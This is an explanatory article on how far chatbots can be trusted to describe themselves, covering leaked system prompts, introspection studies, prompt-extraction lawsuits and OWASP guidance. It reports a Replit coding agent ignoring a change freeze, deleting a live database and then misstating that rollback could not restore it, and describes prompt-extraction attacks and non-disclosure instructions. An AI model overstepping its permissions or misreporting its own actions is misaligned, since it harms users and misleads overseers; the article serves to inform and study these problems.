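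OpenAI has discontinued Operator. In July 2025 it moved Operator's main functions into ChatGPT agent and announced that the separate website would close within weeks (OpenAI, 2025). *OpenAI computer use*, a guide by Orgo, a company that rents out computers for AI agents to operate, reports that OpenAI shut down the preview version of its model for developers on 23 July 2026. Programs that relied on that model have to switch to the current computer tool.

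### The numbers in GPT-5's hidden text

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it gave developers settings for "verbosity" and "reasoning effort". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explained that verbosity could be low, medium or high and controlled the usual length of answers. Reasoning effort could be minimal, low, medium or high and controlled how long the model worked on a problem before answering. Both defaulted to medium, and the announcement gave no numbers for the levels.

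A week later, Tommy Hughes extracted a text that did contain numbers (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*). It set the desired answer length at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, explained what 1 and 10 meant, and ended with the unexplained line "Juice: 64". When Willison supplied a separate system prompt asking for French, the hidden date he had found was still there, so the developer's instructions did not replace OpenAI's.

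Willison could not reproduce the rest of the text but suspected it was accurate, partly because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about the length setting, using the unusual term from Hughes's text but no number, the answer was about 3 out of 10. This is only modest support for the text, because 3 is also a natural guess for a model that describes its answers as concise.

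Two other details agree with OpenAI's own publications. According to the hidden text, the model should treat the length setting only as a default and defer to what users and developers ask for. OpenAI had also told developers that a request for five paragraphs should always produce five paragraphs, whatever the verbosity setting. A line in the hidden text about "channels", which separate the model's reasoning from its final answer, appears word for word in the format guide that OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models. The guide had been public for ten days by then, so the line could have been copied from it. The model could also have learned the line in training if OpenAI trained GPT-5 on the same format.

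Developers were able to test the numbers by changing the settings themselves. In the forum thread *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a user reported which numbers appeared in the hidden text of a later model, GPT-5.1, at each level:

| Level chosen by the developer | Number for reasoning effort ("Juice") | Number for verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | not offered |
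| Low | 16 | 1 |
| Medium | 64 | 2 |
| High | 256 | 5 |

This is better evidence than a single extraction. The developer sets the level in the request to OpenAI's server, not in the conversation, so the model has no command to play along with. If the number the model reports rises and falls with the level, the software is probably writing that number into the context. The table also suggests that "juice" in Hughes's line means the reasoning effort, and that 64 is the value for the default level, medium.

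The thread began with a complaint that low verbosity had no effect when reasoning was off. Both users could be right, because one was describing the length of the answers and the other the hidden text. On the reported scale, going from medium to low only changes the number from 2 to 1. The difference in answer length can also be small. In an example from OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement, the model explained why the sky is blue in 87 words at low verbosity, 95 at medium and about 270 at high. The forum user also found a fixed instruction to be concise in GPT-5.1's hidden text, which could shorten the answers at every level. To settle the complaint, someone would have to ask the same questions many times at low and medium and count the words.

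In another thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer posted hidden text from GPT-5.2. The length setting was 3 again, but "Juice" was 25 with reasoning set to none, compared with 0 in the GPT-5.1 table. OpenAI may have changed the scale, or one of the texts may be wrong. The developer believed that the model was still doing some reasoning and that OpenAI's usage figures left it out until it exceeded 128 tokens. Usage figures are normally a good check on a chatbot's self-reports, because the server, rather than the model, counts the tokens. But if the developer was right, a usage figure of zero would not show which Juice value was correct, because the model could still have done a short stretch of reasoning.

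## The view that a chatbot cannot be relied on to describe itself

Willison, who recovered several of the hidden texts discussed so far, also wrote one of the earliest warnings against asking chatbots about themselves. The warning is compatible with his recoveries, because a system prompt is text in the model's context and the model can copy it. But people also ask a chatbot why it made a mistake, or whether it can undo a deletion, and the context may contain nothing about either. Sceptics hold that such answers are worth very little, however sincere they sound.

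### A voice with no one behind it

In August 2025 the technology journalist Benj Edwards called language models "intelligence without agency" and described their output as a voice "emanating from no one at all", in a passage Willison quoted on his blog. A colleague who says "I can't open that file" has usually tried, but a chatbot can produce the same sentence when no one has tried. *How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, an essay from One Useful Thing, a newsletter on using AI, warns readers against assuming that a chatbot has a coherent personality they are exploring. On this view, asking a chatbot about itself starts a creative writing exercise.

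A chatbot could describe itself reliably without being a person. A thermometer has no self either, and people rely on it because its reading would be different if the temperature were different. A chatbot's self-reports can be tested the same way, by asking whether the answer would have changed if the facts had been different.

Critics give two further reasons to doubt a chatbot's description of itself. First, the model has little information about the system around it. Fern, the invented garden-shop assistant, could not detect that the shop's website had deleted its reply. Second, the user's question is always in the context, even when nothing else relevant is, so its wording can largely determine the reply.

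An early example came in March 2023, in the week Google launched its chatbot Bard. A researcher asked Bard where its training data came from, and Bard listed internal Google data from Gmail among its sources. A screenshot of the answer spread quickly and alarmed people. Google told The Register (2023) that the answer was wrong and that it did not use personal data from Gmail to improve Bard. Blake Lemoine, a former Google employee, maintained that Bard had been trained on Gmail text.

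Google had an interest in denying that Bard was trained on email, so its earlier technical paper on LaMDA, the model behind Bard, is better evidence than its denial. Willison (2023), in *Don’t trust AI to talk accurately about itself*, quoted the paper's breakdown of the training data, half of which came from public forums and the rest from web pages, Wikipedia and programming sites. These shares add up to 100%, so none of it was email, but the list covers only LaMDA's initial training and not whatever Google did later to turn it into Bard.

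Willison argued that a language model has no mechanism for treating "how do you work?" differently from any other question. After the words "Google's internal data", a mention of Search and Gmail is a likely continuation. The model would probably have given the same answer whether or not Google had used anyone's email.

### Questions about the product

Willison pointed out that the ChatGPT of early 2023 could discuss GPT-3 in detail because people had been writing about GPT-3 for years, but its training data could not include descriptions of its own newest model. The same gap helps explain why some models name the wrong company as their developer. Li (2023), writing for the news site 9to5Google, also reminded readers that being made by Google gave Bard no special knowledge of unreleased Google products.

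As a result, a chatbot may appear to have a feature it lacks, or deny having one that its provider added after training ended. Willison saw many people paste a web address into early ChatGPT and ask for a summary of the page. ChatGPT couldn't open the page, but it looked so much as if it could that he wrote a separate article to explain this.

Access to a search engine reduces the problem but introduces new errors. In March 2023 the journalist James Vincent, whom Willison quoted, traced one such error by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Someone asked Bing whether Google had shut down Bard, which was then two days old. Bing wrongly answered yes and cited a news article about a tweet in which Bard had said it was already shut down. Bard had taken this claim from a joke in a forum comment.

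These examples are old, and some chatbots can now draw on product facts in the system prompt or look up their own documentation. But chatbots still cannot reliably describe anything about themselves that is not in their context, and in July 2025 this led one user to believe that a database was permanently lost.

### Replit's rollback

Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was testing Replit's coding agent, a chatbot that can also run commands and change files. Despite an instruction to freeze all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted running commands without permission and "panicking" when its queries came back empty.

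When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

He could have learned this from Replit's documentation. The Stack, a technology news site, found that the company's quick-start guide described rollback as returning a project to an earlier checkpoint and listed database changes among the things it reversed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that backups existed and that users could restore a whole project with one click.

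Lemkin called the agent's statement a lie, but missing information could also explain it. According to The Stack, the agent ran mainly on two general-purpose models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their training would have covered a great deal about databases in general, where deletion is often permanent, but perhaps nothing about this product's rollback feature. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent's context described the feature, or whether he worded his questions as if the data was lost.

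The agent's confession deserves as much caution as its advice. Masad confirmed the deletion, but the agent's claim about rollback was false. Nobody could check its claim that it had panicked, yet headlines and news stories included it. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent said about the database.

### Explanations of its own behaviour

On 11 August 2025, Elon Musk's social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. When users asked why, Grok gave several reasons. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) lists technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and wrong answers that users had reported. Grok also told people that X had suspended it for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. It told an AFP reporter that a July update had loosened its filters, its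 blunter replies had set off hate-speech flags, and xAI had then adjusted its settings. In a post that Gizmodo reproduced, Grok said it had not been suspended and that the rumour was probably misinformation.

The denial was false. One of the other explanations may have been right, but there is no official account to check them against. Musk said the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok did not know the reason for it. He had an interest in playing the episode down, but his second remark fits how such a product works, since X's own systems suspend accounts and don't have to send their reasons to the model.

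One explanation that Grok gave a newspaper for its suspension may have come from Grok's own earlier posts. The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) reports that Grok first called the reason unclear, then added that "Grok itself" had blamed its Gaza comments in posts since deleted. Anyone who treated the later answer as confirming those posts would have counted the same guess twice. Agreement between repeated answers, which supported the study-mode prompt, is therefore much weaker evidence when a chatbot can search for what it said before.

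Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, tested how far a question alone can lead a chatbot to produce an explanation. In a new conversation with no history, Shane told ChatGPT that it had earlier recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive, and that the giraffe now spent its days eating the trees in the courtyard. ChatGPT apologised and explained that it had given too much weight to charisma and "commanding physical presence" and too little to executive competence and opposable thumbs. It also apologised for advising Shane to trade a cow for three beans and for releasing cloned tyrannosaurs in Central Park, and said that robotic ducks were already leading the tyrannosaurs away.

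Because ChatGPT might have been just joining in an obvious joke, Shane also tried a believable complaint, that it had recommended planting radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it apologised, said it had used timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to do better with radishes in future. A gardener who had misremembered the source of the advice would have had no reason to doubt this explanation.

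Shane selected these examples for a blog and didn't count failures, so they don't show how often current chatbots accept a false premise. But they show that a chatbot can explain in detail a past decision it never made. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a milder version that many users will recognise, in which a chatbot agrees that it made a mistake and then makes another.

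Even when the decision is real and the model has written out its reasoning, the stated reasons may not be the actual ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which the correct answer came first in every multiple-choice example in the prompt, and the models followed that pattern. In other experiments, researchers planted hints about the answer. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The survey compares this to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, in which people confidently gave reasons that had demonstrably not caused their choices.

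### Why models guess

Part of the cause is how developers score models. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) summarises a paper by OpenAI researchers, who argue that "I don't know" earns a model the same training score as a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. If each wrong answer instead lost a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right would average *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, points. Guessing would then score better than "I don't know" only when the guess was more likely right than wrong.

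A model trained under the first rule has learned to answer even when it has little information. Fern is in that position when a customer asks how many pictures it will draw in a day.

Asking the model how sure it is helps only a little. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article about research on chatbots' confidence in their own answers, suggests treating stated low confidence as a good sign that an answer is unreliable. High confidence is much less informative because the chatbots in the research tended to be overconfident. Knowing about the problem doesn't protect people much either. Axios reports that Edwards lost a job in early 2026 over AI-fabricated quotations in a published article.

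### Experiments on self-knowledge

Some researchers think the sceptics go too far, and that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example: people know whether they are hungry without having to watch their own behaviour. It is hard to show that a language model's correct self-report came from this kind of access and not from evidence that anyone could use. The temperature experiments failed to show this, because the models judged the temperature from the style of the text.

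In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of that behaviour. They asked questions such as what the second character of the model's reply to a given prompt would be. They trained Meta's Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour, then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same kind of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so it should have done at least as well if the examples contained everything useful for the predictions. In the reverse test, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

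The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from a Claude model. Without further training in self-prediction, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have stayed closer to the old behaviour.

The ability was narrow. Before the special training, the models did about as well as always giving the most common answer would. Even after it, they did no better than that at predicting how long their reply would be or whether a film review they wrote would be favourable. One of the few things in the study that an ordinary user might want to ask about is whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway the model's answer. Llama had no advantage in predicting this about itself. It scored 74.5%, and GPT-4o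 scored 76.5% on the same questions about Llama.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suspected that a model might predict itself well simply because nothing else is as similar to it. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. For each pair, they measured which sentence the model gave the higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a near-twin, such as a copy of the same design trained from a different random start.

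The models mostly chose the right sentence by either method, so they had understood the question. But their answers followed a very similar model's probabilities about as closely as their own. The similarity between two models explained the match, with no detectable added effect when they were the same model. Song and colleagues had not trained their models for the task, as Binder and colleagues had, so this doesn't refute Binder and colleagues' result. It suggests that a model doesn't have such self-knowledge without such training, at least about grammar.

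Another approach is to change a model's internal activity and test whether the model detects the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this at Anthropic with Claude models. Lindsey recorded the network's internal activity as the model prepared to write about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activity for other words. The remaining pattern represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

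To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before writing the word, and then identify it. Claude Opus 4.1 managed this in about 20% of trials at the best setting. None of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Some unreleased versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, often claimed to notice an injected thought when there was none. How readily a model makes things up about itself therefore depends partly on its training. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injected thought.

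In another part of the study, Lindsey forced an unrelated word into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident, but more often accepted the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the matching concept earlier. Claude's judgement that it had meant the word therefore depended on something inside the network, but in the examples Lindsey shows, it made up the reason why the word had come to mind.

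Later work has questioned what the injection test measures. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel repeated it on open models and added a condition in which they left the network unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had passed Lindsey's version, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. The models may have noticed only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, and conclude that the evidence is insufficient, not that models lack introspection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect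 a disturbance without reliably knowing what it is about.

A high score on a test of introspection may not show that a model can inspect itself in general. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 nine short sentences, disturbed its processing of one, and asked it which one. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The model was right in 89.6% of trials when they made the change at the first layer of the network, but in only 37.7% when they made it six layers later. A simple statistical classifier that read the network's activity found the sentence 99.1% of the time, and the classifier beat chance even on an untrained network with random weights. The disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, and a model could report it without any wider ability to inspect itself.

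*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components inside a model that influence whether it reports a disturbance and which position it names. This is good evidence that some self-reports depend on internal states, contrary to a strict version of the sceptics' view. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall results mixed.

These experiments cover a model's predictions of its own replies, its judgements of its own word probabilities, and its detection of artificial changes to its activity. None of them tests whether a model can report its system prompt. They are also irrelevant to the Replit and Grok cases. Even a model that could report perfectly on its own network could not determine from it whether Replit kept backups or why X had suspended an account, because that information is in other software.

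### Where the objection applies

A model can repeat hidden text without introspection, since it only has to copy earlier text in the context. Lindsey compared the two abilities by injecting an unrelated concept while asking Claude either to name the word it was thinking of or to repeat the sentence in front of it. Opus 4.1 could do both over a range of settings, even though naming the concept drew on its internal activity rather than the text.

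Copying also passes the thermometer test, because if the shop removed "winter" from Fern's tool description, an accurate answer about the listed seasons would change too. So the sceptics' argument is weak when applied to a recovered prompt, but strong when applied to much of what people ask next. Fern can report that its instructions mention four seasons, but it is poorly placed to explain why it drew a summer border last week. Questions about abilities fall in between, since the context may or may not contain the answer.

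The objection does apply to recovered prompts in one respect. People who have obtained a hidden text often want to ask the chatbot whether the text is complete and exact. That is a question about how the model produced its answer, and Shane's radish example suggests that a chatbot may well confirm whatever assumption is in the question.

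## The view that hidden instructions should stay confidential

A model can copy its context accurately, so people can obtain text that its owner never meant to publish. Many providers try to prevent this. Patsakis and colleagues searched prompts from 62 companies for wording that guards against disclosure or manipulation, and found it in prompts from 35. Most of these companies relied on an instruction not to disclose the text. The count is approximate because the researchers searched for typical phrases. It also can't measure how well such instructions work, because the collections they searched contain no prompts that stayed secret.

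### What providers want to protect

The most detailed commercial argument for secrecy comes from a lawsuit. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from medical research, sued a Canadian rival, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had tried to obtain the chatbot's system prompt. In the complaint, OpenEvidence (2025) described the prompt as the product of years of investment and experimentation. Companies generally write system prompts after studying what users need and what competing products lack, and only a few OpenEvidence employees may see its prompt. A rival who could get the text by asking would save all that time and money. OpenEvidence argued that if the law allowed this, companies would have less reason to do the work.

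The complaint probably overstates what a rival would gain from a copied prompt. It equates the system prompt with the model's "underlying algorithms", but a copy of the prompt includes neither the trained network nor the constant supply of newly published studies that, according to the complaint, sets OpenEvidence apart from other chatbots.

Still, similar prompt text appears at different companies. Patsakis and colleagues found that half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for Tencent's programming assistant CodeBuddy also appear in the prompt of another assistant, Cline. The sentence that introduces the assistant is identical apart from the name. Cline is open source, so nobody needed to extract its prompt. The overlap between prompts for Anthropic's browser extension and Perplexity's browser assistant reached 40%, but the researchers caution that they cannot tell from the texts whether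 one company influenced the other.

Security researchers worry more about what a prompt reveals about a chatbot's safeguards. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a system prompt may set out which rules take priority, when the model should refuse and which exceptions apply. If Oakhill tells Fern to discuss strong weedkillers only with professional gardeners, anyone who has read that rule knows to claim to be a professional gardener. Zheng and colleagues therefore see extraction as preparation for a larger attack.

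0DIN, a programme that rewards people for reporting weaknesses in AI models, rates prompt extraction as low in severity on its page *Security boundary*. It accepts that companies may want to hide their prompts to keep a competitive advantage or protect sensitive settings, but adds that people do not always regard the text as confidential.

Some products also depend on a character. According to the OpenEvidence complaint, a system prompt sets a chatbot's "personality", and a companion app or a game may offer little besides that personality. If the prompt of a detective game names the murderer, disclosing it spoils the game. Fern's rule about the spring sale is similar, although the shop needs to keep it secret only until 1 March.

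### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

According to the complaint, Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie opened an OpenEvidence account in September 2024 using the identification number of a medical professional in Florida. In November, he allegedly sent dozens of requests, disguised as medical questions, meant to make the chatbot disclose its system prompt. OpenEvidence sued for misappropriation of trade secrets, computer fraud, breach of contract, unfair competition and circumventing copyright protections.

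OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had obtained the text of the prompt "in whole or in part", but only "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something a party believes but does not know first-hand. It did not show that Pathway had the prompt, and it conceded that the full extent of what Pathway had obtained was unclear.

Before the lawsuit, Pathway had told OpenEvidence that the requests were "benign" and compared them to benchmarking, the common practice of testing a competitor's product. OpenEvidence replied that a drinks company may buy and taste a rival's soda, but may not sneak into the rival's premises to get the recipe. This comparison leaves out that a chatbot's customer may be able to get the hidden instructions from the product itself.

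Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025. According to the lawyer Perko in *Defending the Algorithm™*, it argued that questioning a chatbot through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. US trade-secret law generally permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product is made by examining it. Pathway also called the complaint speculative and said that OpenEvidence was trying to block competition, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al* (2025).

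Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if it has value because it is secret and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. OpenEvidence could point to its confidentiality agreements with employees, its terms of use and its efforts to train the model to resist requests for its hidden instructions. Pathway argued that a prompt loses this protection once a chatbot discloses it to users. Writing about a related suit, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) also asked whether details that a chatbot freely provides can still be a trade secret.

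The court never decided this. Doximity, another competitor of OpenEvidence, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations in its existing suit against Doximity.

In the Doximity suit, the defendants admitted that they had caused questions about a system prompt to be submitted, according to the law firm Steptoe. They argued that the text was not secret because any member of the public could have asked for it, and that OpenEvidence had never alleged that they succeeded in getting it. OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade-secret and copyright claims. After another motion to dismiss, the court let its contract claims proceed without deciding whether they were valid. The companies then settled,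 as Hughes (2026) reported on 20 October in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. No court in these cases ruled on whether getting a system prompt by asking for it counts as "improper means", which trade-secret law forbids.

Even a ruling against Pathway might have clarified little for ordinary users, because the complaint concerned a competitor who allegedly used someone else's professional number to get an account. Someone who asks a chatbot for its instructions from their own account isn't impersonating anyone, though they may still be breaking the terms of use. Steptoe suggests that developers put an explicit ban in those terms and back it with technical controls. A ban gives the provider a claim against a user who agreed to it, but it can't make the instructions secret again once someone has posted them in a public collection.

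### OWASP's advice to plan for disclosure

OWASP, a software security organisation, lists prompt extraction among its main risks. But its 2025 entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it to stop unauthorised actions. According to OWASP, the real risk comes from what the developer has put in the prompt or expects it to enforce, not from the disclosure itself.

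Passwords are the clearest case. If Fern's picture service needs a password and Oakhill puts it in the system prompt, the model may repeat it. But the model doesn't need the password to request a picture. Fern can write a request for a small picture of a spring bed, and the shop's server can add the password before passing the request on. The password then never enters the context, so nobody can extract it by questioning Fern. Developers do not always keep passwords and keys out of the prompt. The travel-planning application's prompt, for example, contained the key to a mapping service.

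OWASP's example of an access rule is a bank chatbot whose system prompt limits each customer's transactions to $5,000 a day. OWASP warns that someone who learns of the limit could get round it. Disclosing the number is harmless in itself, but the prompt may be the only thing enforcing the limit, in which case a customer who got the model to ignore its instructions could transfer more. If the bank's server checks every transfer, it will block the excess whatever the model writes.

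For this reason, OWASP wants software outside the model to enforce permissions. That software should be auditable and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. Where an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the permissions it needs. It adds that keeping the exact wording of the instructions secret would not hide the rules for long, because attackers can work out many of them by using the application and watching how it responds.

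OWASP published a new edition of the list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The security company Invicti reports that the entry is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and covers any hidden operational context, not just the system prompt. According to Eric's summary, the new definition includes inferring or reconstructing hidden text as well as extracting it, so a paraphrase can count as exposure. It also covers tool descriptions and any company policies the software retrieves during a conversation. OWASP treats exposure as something that can make other attacks worse, not necessarily as the start of an attack or the final harm.

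OWASP recommends using separate software to inspect a model's replies, but a filter that looks only for exact wording can miss leaks. Eric's experiment used an invented company policy that contained a code string. Of the 20 replies to requests for the policy, 10 contained the exact string. Another nine contained it with a few formatting characters added, so an exact search missed them.

### How well an instruction not to disclose works

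Zheng and colleagues tested whether instructions in a system prompt can protect it. They gave four models prompts whose text the researchers knew, then tried to recover that text under three conditions. The prompt contained no instruction about confidentiality in the first, a plain instruction not to reveal the text in the second, and a much more detailed instruction in the third. The table gives the similarity between the recovered text and the real prompt.

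| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

To get such a score, software first turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. If *a* and *b* are the lists for two texts, their cosine similarity is

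(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where the top multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. Two identical texts score 1, and texts with similar meanings generally score higher than unrelated ones.

An average of 0.719 therefore doesn't mean that the researchers recovered 72% of the words or that 72% of their attempts succeeded. A close paraphrase can score well without copying a single sentence. Some of the score may also come from content that anyone could guess, since prompts for similar assistants tend to resemble each other. Every score stayed above 0.5, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that attackers can still extract substantial information. That interpretation would be more convincing alongside the score of an invented prompt for the same kind of assistant.

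A score for the whole text also can't show whether the chatbot revealed the part that mattered. If Fern disclosed everything except the rule about the spring sale, the recovered text would score highly even though the shop had kept that rule secret.

The scores are more useful for comparing the three conditions. The plain instruction lowered the average by only 6%, and most of that came from Grok, whose score fell by 0.108. Claude's score rose by 0.016, but this is weak evidence that the instruction backfired, because repeated runs on other models in another part of the study usually varied by more than that. The detailed instruction lowered every model's score, by between 15.5% and 21.8%, so it probably gave some protection. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since Claude with no instruction scored lower than GPT-5.2 or Grok with the detailed one. These models date from January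 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better.

Zheng and colleagues, who also tried to extract prompts from 41 commercial models, conclude that current technology cannot keep prompts secret. Simple arithmetic supports this conclusion for popular products. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, because people copy each other's methods and a model may resist the same request every time. But a chatbot can have millions of users, and any one of them who extracts the text can publish it.

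Partial secrecy may still help a company worried about copying. Patsakis and colleagues found that providers changed thousands of words between successive versions of some prompts, so a rival's leaked copy may soon be outdated. Delaying a leak is much less useful for protecting a password, because an attacker may need to use it only once.

### Declining and denying

A provider that wants its instructions kept secret still has to decide what the chatbot should say when asked about them. Fern could reply "I can't share my instructions" or "I don't have any instructions". Both answers hide the spring sale, but the second is false. Bing was instructed to call its rules confidential, which at least let users know that it had rules.

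OpenAI and Anthropic both allow their models to decline to reveal hidden instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, tells a model to refuse when a user probes for privileged information, and not to confirm or deny particular contents, because refusing only some questions could itself give something away. But the versions published in 2025 do not permit the model to lie, even about whether it has information it can't share. By that standard, Fern may refuse to say whether its instructions mention a sale, but may not claim to have no instructions.

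Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. Claude may decline to share a system prompt or say which model a product runs on. A company can also give it a different name and personality, but Claude should not actively deny being Claude, and it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The constitution also holds Claude to a general standard of not lying, and falsely claiming to have no system prompt would break that standard.

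These documents describe how the two companies want their models to behave, but the models may not always behave that way. Other providers may have different rules or none. A chatbot's statement that it has no hidden instructions is therefore weak evidence. The statement may be true, the model may have been instructed to deny having them, or it may have made the statement up. An application's developer may not know whether there are hidden instructions either, as the hidden date that Willison found in GPT-5 shows.

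## The view that providers should publish the instructions

If a provider publishes its instructions, its chatbot no longer has to avoid questions about them. Supporters of publication argue mainly that it gives users a better description of the product and lets them see what the provider told the chatbot to say or leave out.

### The prompt as a manual

The first reason, as Willison (2025) wrote on 25 September, is that a company hiding its agent's system prompt and tool descriptions is deliberately keeping "the most useful documentation describing your service" from its most sophisticated users.

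Willison's own experience that summer supports this. Anthropic released two major features for its Claude apps within a couple of days, documented only in short social media announcements, and he had to work out for himself what they could do.

When Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude 4 models in May 2025, Willison (2025) called them "a sort of unofficial manual" in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. The published prompts left out the tool descriptions, so he used a leaked copy from Pliny's collection. In that copy, the instructions for web search alone were 6,471 tokens long. Claude was supposed to answer from memory when the information was stable, and to search more as questions got harder, from no searches to more than five. A user who knows this can ask for a thorough search when an answer from memory isn't enough.

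Anthropic was still leaving out the tool descriptions in April 2026, so Willison (2026) asked Claude for them. It listed 23 tools, including ones that fetch sports results, display recipes and search past conversations. People who don't know that Claude can do these things may never ask it to. But the list was Claude's own report, and users would not have had to check an official one.

Providers write prompts for the model rather than for customers, so a published prompt may not tell customers what they need to know about a product. Publishing Fern's tool description, for instance, would not tell them whether the season option still works.

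### What a chatbot must not mention

Suppose a customer asks Fern in February what twenty lavenders would cost. Fern quotes the full price without saying that a discount is coming, because Oakhill has told it not to mention the spring sale before 1 March. Keeping quiet about a sale is ordinary business, but the same kind of rule matters more in a chatbot that people consult about politics or their health.

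Claude's published prompt from May 2025 contained two rules that users would have had trouble noticing from a conversation. If Claude could not or would not help, it was not to say why, because Anthropic thought explanations came across as "preachy and annoying". Claude was also to answer innocuous questions about its preferences or experiences as if they were hypothetical, without mentioning that it was doing so. Without reading the published prompt, someone who asked about its favourite book could easily have taken the answer for a sincere self-report.

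Willison pointed out a more troubling rule in the search instructions in Pliny's copy. Claude was never to apologise for or admit to copyright infringement, even if a user accused it, on the grounds that it is not a lawyer. Anthropic had left all the tool instructions out of the official version, so it probably did not single this rule out. But if the copy is accurate, people who read only the official version, which included the instruction to avoid flattery, did not learn of a rule that protected Anthropic's legal position.

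### Anthropic's dated archive

Alex Albert, then Anthropic's head of developer relations, announced on 26 August 2024 that the company would publish Claude's system prompts. The oldest entries in its archive of these prompts date from July 2024. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports that experts broadly welcomed the move and saw it as an attempt to gain an edge over OpenAI.

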